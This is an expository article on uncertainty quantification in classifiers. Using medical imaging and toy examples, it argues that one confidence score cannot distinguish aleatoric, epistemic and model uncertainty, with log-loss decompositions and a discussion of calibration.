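# Why a Single Confidence Score Cannot Separate Aleatoric, Epistemic and Model Uncertainty in a Classifier

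## What a classifier's confidence number is

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. Most classifiers also output a confidence score, a number between 0 and 1 that rates the certainty of the prediction. People use this score to decide whether to act on the prediction or ask an expert. A prediction can be uncertain because of noisy labels (aleatoric uncertainty), scarce or unfamiliar data (epistemic uncertainty), or a kind of model that cannot represent the true relationship between inputs and classes (model uncertainty).

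A medical example shows where the confidence number comes from. Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, built neural networks that detect diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina, in photographs of the back of the eye. Their main dataset held 35,126 training photographs, which clinicians had graded from 0 (no retinopathy) to 4 (the most advanced form). About 73% had grade 0. The researchers merged the grades into two classes, healthy and diseased, with disease starting at grade 1 in one version of the task and at grade 2 in the other.

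### From labelled photographs to probabilities

Each training example pairs an input x, here the pixels of a photograph, with a label y. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019), an introduction to the subject, sets out the usual assumption that these pairs are drawn independently from one unknown distribution. The input does not usually determine the label. If 30 of every 100 photographs with the features x are labelled "diseased", the true label distribution, p*(y|x), gives 0.3 to "diseased" and 0.7 to "healthy". Nobody observes p* directly, so the network has to estimate it from a training set with one label per photograph.

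A neural network turns the pixels into a score zₖ for each class k, by a long series of arithmetic steps whose adjustable numbers are its weights. A score can be any real number. The softmax function then converts the scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

p(k|x) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give each class a probability of 0.5. If the score for "diseased" is higher by 2.2, the probabilities are 0.9 for "diseased" and 0.1 for the other class. Together, the class probabilities are the classifier's predictive distribution.

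Softmax guarantees only that the outputs are positive and sum to one. This is true even of an untrained network with random weights, whose outputs are meaningless as probabilities. We can read a trained network's outputs as probabilities because training minimises the log loss, also called cross-entropy. For a single example, the log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. Suppose the network gives "diseased" a probability of 0.9 and "healthy" 0.1. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.105 if the correct label is "diseased" and 2.303 if it is "healthy", so the confident mistake is penalised about 22 times as heavily as the confident success.

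Now take all the photographs with the same features x, and write p* for the share of them with the label "diseased" and q for the network's output. The average loss over these photographs is

L(q) = −p* ln q − (1 − p*) ln(1 − q)

The slope of the average log loss is −p*/q + (1 − p*)/(1 − q), where p* is the true frequency and q is the network's output. It is zero only at q = p*, so the average loss is lowest when the network outputs the true frequency. Statisticians call a loss with this property strictly proper. If p* is 0.7, an output of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.611, while 0.9 has 0.765 and 0.5 has 0.693. The extra loss from a wrong q is called the regret, which is 0.154 for an output of 0.9 in this example. For log loss, the regret equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another (*On loss functions and regret bounds for multi-category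 classification*, 2020).

Only the true class frequencies minimise the average loss, even with three or more classes, although the loss on any one example depends only on the probability of the correct class. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) discusses this point. Outputs of (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) have the same loss on an example of class 1. But in a population with true frequencies of (0.8, 0.2, 0), a fifth of the examples belong to class 2, and the second output has a higher loss on those.

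The argument assumes that the loss is averaged over the whole population and that q can be chosen freely for every x. Neither assumption holds in real training. The network is trained on a finite sample, and a large network can push its loss on that sample towards zero by fitting the individual labels, which leads to outputs near 0 and 1 that don't match how often disease occurs in new photographs. Engineers also alter the loss for good practical reasons. Leibig and colleagues gave errors on diseased eyes more weight to offset the large majority of healthy ones. If 27% of photographs show disease and the weights are inversely proportional to class frequency, the expected loss for a photograph with a true 27% chance of disease is lowest at an output of 0.5 instead of 0.27. Such a network may still separate healthy from diseased eyes well, but its output no longer estimates p* unless someone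 corrects for the weights.

### Largest probability and entropy

A confidence score is any single number computed from the predictive distribution. The simplest is the largest class probability. With two classes, outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 give a score of 0.9, and outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 give the lowest possible score, 0.5. Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, use one minus the largest probability, which is the chance that the predicted class is wrong if the predictive distribution is correct.

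The other common score is the Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes:

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. An output of 0.5 for "diseased" gives

H = −0.5 log₂ 0.5 − 0.5 log₂ 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 bit,

which is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss and the maximum for two classes. An output of 0.9 gives

H = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits.

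Entropy is zero when the output is exactly 0 or 1. High entropy means low confidence, whereas a high value for the largest probability means high confidence.

With two classes, the largest probability and the entropy rank all photographs identically, because each is a function of the other. With more classes, the rankings can differ. The lists (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) share a largest probability of 0.6, but their entropies are 0.971 and 1.371 bits, because entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is distributed. Both scores are computed from the predictive distribution alone.

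### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, 90% of the photographs to which it gives a 0.9 probability of disease should show disease. In symbols, P(Y = diseased | output = s) = s for every value s. Silva Filho and colleagues trace the idea to weather forecasting, where a forecaster who announces an 80% chance of rain on many days should see rain on about 80% of them. Calibration is a property of a long run of predictions, so no single case can confirm or refute it. A calibrated classifier can also be useless. If a program gave every eye in the retinal dataset a 27% chance of disease, it would be almost perfectly calibrated, but its output would not help distinguish one patient from another. With more than two classes, many researchers check only the largest probability, which is a weaker requirement than checking the probabilities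 of all the classes. A classifier is overconfident if it is right less often than its largest probability implies, and underconfident if it is right more often.

Minimising log loss does not ensure calibration. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves that a two-class classifier is perfectly calibrated exactly when no remapping of its outputs, such as turning every 0.9 into 0.8, would lower its loss on the population. Flexible networks can often learn such remappings during training, which may be why many of them come out well calibrated. Simpler models cannot, and the paper gives the example of logistic regression on a problem with one feature. Examples of the first class are spread evenly between −3 and 1, and those of the second between −1 and 3, so the true probability of the second class is 0 below −1, one half from −1 to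 1, and 1 above that. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve, which cannot match these steps, so even the best fit is badly miscalibrated however much data there is.

How closely confidence matches accuracy varies with the network and the data. Researchers usually sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps into an expected calibration error. Studies from the late 2010s mostly found overconfidence. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found underconfidence in several newer networks on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.094. An older network, the Vision Transformer, had lower accuracy (81.8%) but a smaller calibration error (0.038). Dividing ConvNeXt's pre-softmax scores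 by a single constant, fitted on held-out labelled images, cut its error to 0.016. On four medical image datasets, two of them with two classes, ConvNeXt was instead better calibrated than the Vision Transformer. A hospital that wants to read a confidence of 0.9 as a 90% chance of being right therefore has to check the network's calibration on its own patients.

### A distribution over predictions

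So far the classifier has produced one probability of disease, θ, for each photograph. Limited data cannot determine the right value of θ exactly, but a learner can represent this uncertainty with a second-order distribution, Q. This is a distribution over possible predictive distributions, and it describes how plausible each one is. With two classes, θ alone determines the predictive distribution, so Q is a curve over the interval from 0 to 1.

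The Beta distribution is a convenient family of such curves. Beta(α, β) has a density proportional to θ^(α−1) × (1−θ)^(β−1) and a mean of α/(α+β). Suppose a doctor has a stack of graded photographs that all share the features x, and starts with no preference among values of θ, which is the flat curve Beta(1, 1). Each diseased photograph adds one to α and each healthy one adds one to β. After seven diseased and one healthy, Q is Beta(8, 2), with a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.12. After seventy diseased and ten healthy, the extra evidence has narrowed the curve to Beta(71, 11), with a mean of 0.87 and a standard deviation of 0.04. The Dirichlet distribution serves the same purpose for three or more classes.

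Real photographs do not come in stacks of identical copies, so a network has to carry what it learns from one image over to others through its weights. Bayesian inference handles this by putting the distribution on the weights. It starts from a prior p(h), which says how plausible each setting h of the weights is before any data, and multiplies it by the probability of the training labels under that setting. After rescaling, the result is the posterior:

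p(h|D) = p(h) × p(D|h) / p(D)

where D is the training data. To get Q for a particular photograph, one runs the photograph through every setting of the weights, notes the θ that each produces, and weights each θ by the posterior. One posterior can give a narrow Q for one eye and a wide Q for another, depending on whether the plausible settings agree about that eye.

Nobody can compute this exactly for a large network. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) surveys the substitutes, some of which approximate the posterior while others bypass it. The most direct is an ensemble, a set of models trained for the same task whose differing outputs serve as samples from Q. The members differ because they start from different random weights or are trained on different data. Detavernier and De Bock, for instance, train ten models, each on a fresh sample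 drawn with replacement from the training set. Gillis and Trappenberg rate ensembles of complete networks as the gold standard for the quality of their uncertainty estimates, but also among the most computationally demanding methods. An ensemble's spread still depends on choices such as the number of members and how they vary, so another team's approximation of Q might be somewhat different.

Leibig and colleagues used dropout, a method that takes less computation. Their networks randomly switch off a fifth of the units after each convolutional layer, and the researchers kept dropout on when they tested new photographs, so θ could vary between runs. Running one photograph through the network 100 times took less than 200 milliseconds. For one diseased eye, every run returned 1.0. For a healthy eye, the runs averaged 0.36 with a standard deviation of 0.14, and the network labelled it correctly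 because the average was below the threshold of 0.5. For another healthy eye, the runs averaged 0.68 with a standard deviation of 0.27, and the network wrongly labelled it "diseased".

In each case the prediction was the average of the runs, and probability theory requires this. If the chance of disease is θ, and Q describes the belief about θ, then the overall chance of disease is

P(diseased | x, D) = ∫ θ dQ(θ) = the mean of Q.

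If Q is a Beta distribution, its mean is α/(α+β). For an ensemble, the mean is the average of the members' outputs, so five networks with outputs of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75 give 0.85. The mean is also the best answer under log loss for someone who believes Q. That person's expected loss is L(q) with p* replaced by the mean of Q, and it is smallest when q equals that mean.

An ordinary network, trained once and run once, gives a single θ and no Q. Leibig and colleagues note that with a large training set this value may be close to the mean of Q, but this is not guaranteed. The largest probability and the entropy are both calculated from the number the classifier reports, whether that is the single output or the mean. A doctor who receives "diseased, 85%" from the five networks does not see their separate outputs, or the data and assumptions that produced them.

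## Three reasons a prediction can be uncertain

We can define the three sources of uncertainty exactly by comparing the true label distribution p*(y|x), the best model in the class the engineer chose, and the model that training produces. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use this comparison, and *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Random Forests* (Shaker and Hüllermeier, 2020) applies it to classifiers that output probabilities.

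A model class is the set of models that training searches over, such as all logistic regressions or all settings of one network's weights. The best model in the class, b(y|x), is the one with the lowest average log loss over the whole population. Finding it would take unlimited data and perfect training. The learned model, p̂(y|x), is the result of training on the available data.

Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread of p*. If 30 of every 100 photographs with the features x show a diseased eye, a doctor who knows this frequency still cannot tell from x which 30 they are. Model uncertainty is the gap between p* and b, and it is zero if the model class contains p*. Epistemic uncertainty is the gap between b and p̂, which usually shrinks as the training set grows.

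Hüllermeier and Waegeman call the gap between b and p̂ "approximation uncertainty". Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, prefer "estimation uncertainty", because statisticians already use "approximation error" for the gap between p* and b. Both groups classify model uncertainty as epistemic, whereas some other authors classify it as aleatoric.

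### How the expected loss divides

Under log loss, the spread and the two gaps become amounts that add up. For any label y,

−ln p̂(y|x) = −ln p*(y|x) + ln [p*(y|x) / b(y|x)] + ln [b(y|x) / p̂(y|x)]

because p* and b cancel on the right-hand side. Averaging over the labels, with the frequencies p*(y|x), gives

expected log loss = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ b) + Σ_y p*(y|x) ln [b(y|x) / p̂(y|x)]

The entropy H(p*) is the aleatoric part, measured in nats if the logarithms are natural. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p* ‖ b) is the model part and the sum over y is the epistemic part; together they make up the regret. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) note in *Position* that every strictly proper loss separates similarly into an entropy and a divergence.

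Suppose half of a clinic's patients have had diabetes for many years and half for only a few. Retinal disease affects 90% of the long-standing cases and 50% of the recent ones. The features x record which group a patient belongs to, but the chosen class contains only models that give every patient the same probability of disease. The best of these outputs 0.7, the overall frequency. An engineer then trains a model on ten patients, eight of whom have the disease, and it outputs 0.8. The expected log loss, in nats, divides as follows (the figures are rounded):

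| Patients | Aleatoric part | Model part | Epistemic part | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-standing diabetes | 0.325 | 0.116 | −0.080 | 0.362 |
| Recent diabetes | 0.693 | 0.087 | 0.136 | 0.916 |
| Average | 0.509 | 0.102 | 0.028 | 0.639 |

The epistemic part is negative for patients with long-standing diabetes because the learned output of 0.8 happens to be closer to the true 0.9 than the best model's 0.7 is. Its average over the population cannot be negative, because b has the lowest average loss in the class by definition.

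The engineer could remove the model uncertainty here by using a larger class of models that allows a separate probability for each group. The best model in that class would match the true frequencies exactly, but each probability would be estimated from only about five patients instead of ten. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this trade-off with rectangles that label points inside them positive and points outside them negative. If the sides must be parallel to the axes, all the rectangles that fit the training data give the same label to two of three new points. If tilted rectangles are also allowed, the labels of all three points depend on which rectangle is chosen.

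The gap can also be small by luck. Ten randomly chosen patients would include exactly seven with the disease about 27% of the time, and the learned model would then output 0.7, with no gap. But an engineer who had seen only those ten patients could not know the gap was zero. The gap is an error, and epistemic uncertainty means not knowing its size or direction.

For this reason, Jiménez and colleagues average over all the training sets and training runs that could have occurred. The resulting models vary with the choice of examples and the training procedure. The models can also share a systematic error, which Jiménez and colleagues call estimation bias. One cause is regularisation, techniques that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely. If the engineer in the example penalised outputs far from 0.5, the learned probability would tend to fall below 0.7 whichever ten patients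 were chosen.

### Inputs from a different population

So far, we have assumed that the patients in training and in use come from the same population. Distribution shift breaks this assumption and is a second source of epistemic uncertainty. The "best" model is the one that performs best on average over some population, and for a classifier in use, the relevant population is the patients it will be used on. Even a large training set may contain almost no information about that population.

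Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives a small example. The input X is either 0 or 1, and every training example has X = 0, where the labels are fair coin flips. At X = 1 the label is always the same, but one hidden coin flip decided in advance whether it is 0 or 1. A learner can therefore only give each label a probability of 0.5 at X = 1. One labeled example at X = 1 would remove that uncertainty, but another million at X = 0 would not reduce it.

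The example also works when the training set merely has too few inputs with X = 1. If one example in a hundred had X = 1, a training set of 100 would include at least one about 63% of the time. Young proves that the amount of data needed is inversely proportional to the share of examples with X = 1, even when their labels are somewhat noisy.

Shift can also change the true label distribution. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of estimating a coin's bias from a series of tosses when someone might replace the coin at any moment. If the labels for x follow a new distribution p̃(y|x), the expected log loss is H(p̃) + KL(p̃ ‖ p̂), and we can't tell from the old data how far p̃ is from p*. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, count this uncertainty as epistemic too, because it comes from not knowing whether the model still applies.

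### Where the distinction came from

The distinction is much older than machine learning. Understanding Uncertainty's *Two faces of probability* explains that people use the word "probability" for both randomness and a lack of knowledge, and that the philosopher Ian Hacking called it "Janus-faced" in 1975, after the Roman god with two faces. According to Gruber and colleagues, the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" first described views of probability in the period from Pascal to Laplace. A probability is the stable frequency of an event in the aleatory view and a degree of belief in the epistemic view.

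Risk analysts later applied the same words to the uncertainty in their models. Hora (1996) related epistemic uncertainty to knowledge of how a system behaves, which could include expert judgement, additional variables and the right kind of model. Hora also argued that it often cannot be clearly separated from aleatory uncertainty. Senge and colleagues (2014) brought the distinction into machine learning, where they measured the two separately and applied the approach to medical decisions, and Kendall and Gal (2017) promoted it in deep learning.

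The meaning of "epistemic uncertainty" narrowed over time. Kendall and Gal described it as "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data". Gruber and colleagues connect this narrowing to the rise of deep networks, which many researchers assume are flexible enough to represent the truth, so that only the right weights remain to be found. Hüllermeier and Waegeman's 2021 survey is organised around reducibility, with epistemic uncertainty as the reducible part and aleatoric uncertainty as the irreducible part. One of their examples is the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". Someone who speaks no Swahili may be as unsure of the answer as of a coin toss, but a dictionary would settle it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman also discuss what "reducible" means, which is complicated.

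### What "irreducible" depends on

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and covers it before anyone can look. The uncertainty seemed to be pure chance before the toss, but now it seems epistemic because there is a fact to discover. Fox and Ulkumen (2011) draw a similar contrast in the raid on Osama bin Laden's compound. Whether he was inside was already settled, while the success of the raid lay in the future. They argue that the two forms of uncertainty are not mutually exclusive.

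Under the definitions above, it doesn't matter whether the coin has already been tossed, only whether the features determine the label. Half of all covered coins show heads, so p* is still 0.5 for anyone with no other information, and a model that outputs 0.5 already matches it. Diagnosis from a photograph is always like this, because the eye is either healthy or diseased before the camera takes the picture.

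A pseudo-random digit is a harder case. The computer calculates each digit by applying a fixed formula to an internal number, its state. If x contains nothing about the state, each digit has a true frequency of 0.1. The entropy is ln 10, or 2.303 nats, and all of it is aleatoric. If x contains the state, p* gives one digit a probability of 1, and the aleatoric part is zero. A classifier might still output 0.1 for every digit and have the same expected loss of 2.303 nats. This loss is model uncertainty if no model in the class can do better, and epistemic uncertainty if the class contains the formula but training failed to find it.

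Haußmann and colleagues make a similar point about a die, whose roll anyone could predict with enough information about its motion. But they add that, in standard quantum mechanics, no additional variable or richer model can predict when a radioactive atom will decay. Physical law therefore makes some aleatoric uncertainty irreducible. Most of the uncertainty in a medical classifier is probably more like the uncertainty about the die, which more information could reduce.

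Adding information to the features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose 30% of patients with the features x have a disease, so the entropy is 0.611 nats. Adding the result of a blood test that settles every diagnosis would reduce the aleatoric part to zero. A less accurate test might be positive for a quarter of these patients. Suppose 90% of those who test positive have the disease, compared with 10% of those who test negative. The overall frequency is still 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3, but the entropy is 0.325 nats after either result. The test removes 0.286 nats of uncertainty that no number of additional training photographs could have removed.

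Gruber and colleagues use the variance of the label for the same comparison. If Z is a feature missing from x, then

Var(Y|x) = E[Var(Y|x, Z)] + E[(E[Y|x, Z] − E[Y|x])²]

With Y = 1 for disease and 0 for health, the variance without the test is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. After the test, 0.09 of this remains. The other 0.12 comes from the difference between the two groups of patients. A new feature cannot raise the variance on average, but it can raise it for particular patients. If a positive result had meant a 50% chance of disease, the variance for those patients would have risen from 0.21 to 0.25.

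However, Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that new features tend to increase epistemic uncertainty, because a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data. The blood test might therefore help a hospital with records of 50,000 tested patients more than one with records of 50.

A chatbot can acquire new information in the middle of a task. Suppose a user asks what year the world war ended, and the chatbot considers 1918 and 1945 equally likely to be the answer the user wants. More historical knowledge would not tell it which war the user meant, but asking "the First or the Second?" would. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a blog post from the machine learning conference ICLR, uses follow-up questions to show that both "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are defensible labels for such uncertainty. It is aleatoric because better training cannot remove it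 at a fixed point in the conversation, and epistemic because the chatbot can reduce it by asking. A change in the set of features might explain this conflict for the blood test, but it does not here, because the input is a string of text both before and after the question.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, resolve the conflict in favour of "epistemic". They define epistemic uncertainty as whatever an available experiment could reduce, and treat a clarifying question as an experiment. If C is the user's reply, the expected reduction is

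I(Y; C|x) = H(Y|x) − E[H(Y|x, C)]

For the question about the war, this is ln 2 − 0 = 0.693 nats. The same formula gives the 0.286 nats from the blood test, with the test result in place of the reply. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues note that Hou and colleagues (2024) had already computed this quantity for ambiguous questions and called it aleatoric, while also proposing to reduce it by asking the user.

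In the terminology used here, the uncertainty about the war is aleatoric given the conversation so far, though a useful reply can reduce it by changing x. It is "irreducible" only in the sense that more training examples with the same features would not help. Young's example shows that "reducible" needs a similar qualification, since the uncertainty at X = 1 is epistemic even though more data of the usual kind will never remove it. Young therefore treats reducibility as depending on both the uncertainty and the permitted way of collecting data.

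### A modeller's choice or a fact

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) take this relativity further in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, a paper on structural safety. They treat an uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering data or refining the model, and as aleatoric if the modeller sees none. The label therefore depends on what the modeller decides to work on. A hospital with a laboratory could call the uncertainty before a blood test epistemic, while the makers of a phone app that only takes photographs could call the same uncertainty aleatoric. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) similarly describes the boundary as a decision about where to stop refining a model.

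The labels still matter, as Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen explain, because epistemic uncertainty can make events depend on each other. Suppose ten patients share the features x, and a doctor gives each a 50% chance of disease. If the doctor knows that the true frequency is 0.5, the outcomes are independent, and the chance that all ten patients are ill is about 0.001. If the doctor instead believes that the true frequency is either 0 or 1, with equal odds, that chance is 0.5. A planner who treated the outcomes as independent in the second case would badly underestimate the risk of needing ten beds at once. Engineers face the same problem when one unknown property affects many parts of a structure.

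The opposing view starts from p*(y|x). Gruber and colleagues hold that the relationship between features and labels exists whether or not anyone has modelled it. They define aleatoric uncertainty as the variance of the label given x, and count everything else as epistemic. The modeller still chooses x, but if two engineers use the same features for the same patients, the entropy is 0.611 nats for both, whatever they call it. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) defend a similar position in engineering in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*. They argue that the wind on a building is random, while an engineer's model of it rests on limited records and improves as the records grow.

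The objective view needs one addition, because p*(y|x) also depends on the population. Averaging over the missing feature Z gives

p*(y|x) = Σ_z p(y|x, z) p(z|x)

In the clinic above, a quarter of the patients with features x would test positive, and 30% had the disease. If half of the patients with the same features at another clinic would test positive, then 50% of them have the disease (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5). The recorded features and the meaning of a test result are the same in both clinics, but the true label distribution differs.

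The two views are compatible if they concern different questions. The modeller decides which features to record, which population to serve and whether to allow further tests or questions. Once the features and the population are fixed, the spread of p* is a matter of fact, and renaming it cannot make a diagnosis more certain. But that spread is very hard to observe. No two retinal photographs are exactly alike, so a hospital has to estimate p* from similar ones, and which photographs count as similar depends on a model.

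## Why one number cannot tell the three apart

A doctor who receives a score of 0.5 may wonder whether to order a blood test, collect more training photographs or replace the model. Each remedy suits a different source of uncertainty, but the score does not identify the source. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that a single probability distribution does not separate randomness from ignorance. In an example they take from Kull and Flach (2014), one forecaster has good evidence for a 50% chance of rain and another's 20% is a rough guess from scarce data, but the percentages alone do not show how much evidence supports them.

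The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A confidence score is a function of the predictive distribution, and the predictive distribution is the mean of Q.
2. Situations with different sources of uncertainty can have the same mean.
3. Therefore no function of the score, or even of the whole list of class probabilities, can identify the source in every situation.

No rule can always identify the source of uncertainty from the score alone. Two situations can have the same predictive distribution but different sources of uncertainty. They then have the same score, so any rule gives the same answer for both, and at least one of those answers is wrong. Giving the rule all the class probabilities does not help, because those are the same too.

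The first premise holds for Bayesian models and ensembles. An ordinary network has no Q, but the argument still applies if we replace the mean with the network's single list of probabilities.

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare two beliefs about θ, the probability of the positive class. The first is uniform between 0 and 1, which usually represents complete ignorance. The second puts half its weight on θ = 0 and half on θ = 1, so the learner knows that the label is always the same but not which label it is. Both beliefs have a mean of 0.5, so the predicted label has an entropy of 1 bit under each. A third belief, uniform between 0.45 and 0.85, has a mean of 0.65 and a lower entropy, 0.934 bits, although Wimmer and colleagues consider a learner with this belief less informed than one with the second. They accept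 that uncertainty about the next label may be the same under the first two beliefs, and for some decisions only that uncertainty matters.

### Three classifiers that report 0.5

Suppose a doctor starts with the flat curve Beta(1, 1) and grades 998 photographs that share the features x. Half show disease, so Q is now Beta(500, 500), with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.016. The doctor knows the frequency of disease almost exactly, and the remaining uncertainty is aleatoric.

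A colleague who has not seen any such photographs still has Beta(1, 1). Its mean is also 0.5, but its standard deviation is 0.289. If the next ten photographs all showed disease, the experienced doctor's estimate would rise only to 0.505, while the colleague's would rise to 0.917.

Model uncertainty needs another example. A staircase has a light with one switch at the top and one at the bottom, and the light is on when exactly one switch is up. Computer scientists call this pattern XOR, short for "exclusive or". The features x₁ and x₂ are 1 for a switch that is up and 0 for one that is down, and all four combinations are equally common. The labels contain no noise, because the switches determine whether the light is on. An engineer fits a logistic regression to unlimited records of this kind:

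p(on|x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)))

The best weights are all zero. The slopes of the average log loss with respect to w₀, w₁ and w₂ are the averages of (p − y), (p − y)x₁ and (p − y)x₂, where y is 1 if the light is on. With zero weights, p is 0.5 for every record. The light is on in half of all records, in half of those with x₁ = 1 and in half of those with x₂ = 1, so all three slopes are zero. The loss is strictly convex in the weights, so this is its only minimum. Every fitted prediction is therefore 0.5, with an entropy of 1 bit.

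Dividing the expected log loss as in the previous section gives an aleatoric part of zero, an epistemic part of zero, and a model part of ln 2, or 0.693 nats. The engineer could remove nearly all of the model part by adding an interaction term, w₃x₁x₂. With weights of −5, 10, 10 and −20, the model gives "on" a probability of 0.993 when exactly one switch is up and 0.007 otherwise.

| | Established noise | Ignorance | Wrong kind of model |
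|---|---|---|---|
| Q | Beta(500, 500) | Beta(1, 1) | all weight on 0.5 |
| Standard deviation of Q | 0.016 | 0.289 | 0 |
| Reported probability | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Useful remedy | new features | more labelled examples | an interaction term |

Someone with access to Q could use its width to tell ignorance from established noise, but not to detect that the model is the wrong kind. Unlimited data leave only one plausible setting of the weights, so Q is as narrow for the staircase light as for a thoroughly studied coin. An ensemble would not detect the problem either. If the engineer trained ten logistic regressions on separate samples of 10,000 records, their predictions would have a standard deviation of only about 0.009. The usual split into average noise and disagreement would then attribute almost all of the one bit of entropy to noise, although the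 light has none.

Jiménez and colleagues found the same kind of error in an ensemble of neural networks that predicted a number instead of a class. The true curve rose and fell rapidly in one region, where the data contained almost no noise. Regularisation kept the networks from following the curve there, so they made similar mistakes. The ensemble overestimated the noise in that region, and its estimate of epistemic uncertainty stayed low. They argue that such estimates cannot include model uncertainty, because Q contains no information about the true distribution beyond what the models have learned.

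Wimmer and colleagues leave misspecification out of their analysis. They note that this omission is common because misspecification is difficult to treat formally. In the staircase light example, the light is off in every training record where the switches are in the same position, but the model gives a probability of 0.5 that it is on. An engineer could find this mistake by comparing predictions with labels for each combination of switches, but not by examining the predictions alone.

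### What a score near 1 rules out

The three examples all have a mean of 0.5, but the argument holds for any mean strictly between 0 and 1. For instance, Beta(8, 2) and Beta(800, 200) both have a mean of 0.8, but the second represents a hundred times as much evidence. A mean of exactly 0 or 1 does determine Q, because all of its weight must then lie on that value.

When Q's mean is close to 1, Q cannot be very wide. If the mean is 0.99, at most 2% of Q's weight can lie at or below 0.5, because any more would pull the mean below 0.99 even if all the remaining weight were at 1. A score this high therefore limits both the expected noise and the learner's uncertainty about the frequency.

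A confidence score does not limit the model's error, because the model can assign most of the probability to a wrong answer. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two images that EfficientNet, an image classifier, misclassified with high confidence. It labelled one "typewriter keyboard" with a probability of 83% and the other "stone wall" with 88%.

### Hiding several numbers in one

A single number can encode three values, because its digits can carry any amount of information. Suppose the aleatoric, epistemic and model parts are 0.62, 0.15 and 0.08. Taking one decimal digit from each in turn gives 0.610258, and anyone who knows the rule can recover all three.

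The argument holds because it defines a confidence score as a function of the predictive distribution. The three parts are not in the predictive distribution, so the engineer would have to calculate them from something else before interleaving their digits. The definition must also exclude information hidden in the probabilities themselves. An engineer could round each probability to three decimal places and use the later digits to record the width of Q. Changing a probability of 0.5 by 0.0001 raises the expected log loss by only about 0.00000002 nats, so training would do little to prevent this. But the reported distribution would no longer be exactly the mean of Q, so the first premise would be false.

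People expect a confidence score to change gradually, so that similar situations have similar scores. This assumption also rules out interleaving, even for scores that use the whole of Q. If the epistemic and model parts are zero and the aleatoric part rises from 0.59 to 0.60, the interleaved number jumps from 0.500900 to 0.600000.

No cleverer way of encoding two quantities as one number avoids the problem, because no continuous function assigns a different number to every point in a square. Such a function would map the square onto an interval. Removing a point from the middle of the interval would split it in two, but removing the matching point from the square leaves the square connected, and a continuous function cannot split a connected set. The same is true of three quantities, because fixing one leaves a square of values for the other two.

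### Calibration does not help

The logistic regression for the staircase light is perfectly calibrated because it always outputs 0.5 and the light is on half of the time. Calibration therefore cannot rule out model uncertainty.

The same problem can occur at any score strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose a calibrated classifier gives 1,000 patients a 0.7 probability of disease, and 700 of them have it. Given the features x, each patient might have a true probability of 0.7, or 700 might have a true probability of 1 and the other 300 a true probability of 0. In the first case, all of the uncertainty is aleatoric. In the second, a better model or more data could in principle lead to a correct diagnosis for everyone.

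Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, study the variation in true probability among inputs with the same score. If s is the score and c is the frequency of disease among patients with that score, the average log loss is

average loss = average KL(c ‖ s) + average KL(p* ‖ c) + average H(p*)

The first term is the calibration loss, which is zero for a calibrated classifier. The second is the grouping loss, and the third is the aleatoric part. When all 1,000 patients have a true probability of 0.7, the grouping loss is zero and the aleatoric part is 0.611 nats. When each patient's true probability is either 1 or 0, the grouping loss is 0.611 nats and the aleatoric part is zero. The calibration error and the average log loss are the same for both groups.

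Most real cases probably lie between these extremes. In an example from Perez-Lebel and colleagues, a classifier gives everyone in a group a 0.6 probability of cancer, but the actual rate is 100% in one subgroup and 20% in another. If the subgroups are equally large, 0.250 nats of the 0.673-nat loss are aleatoric and 0.423 are grouping loss. The grouping loss could come from too little data or from the wrong kind of model, and its size does not distinguish between them.

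Recalibration gives people who shared an old score the same new score, so it cannot separate those with cancer from the rest.

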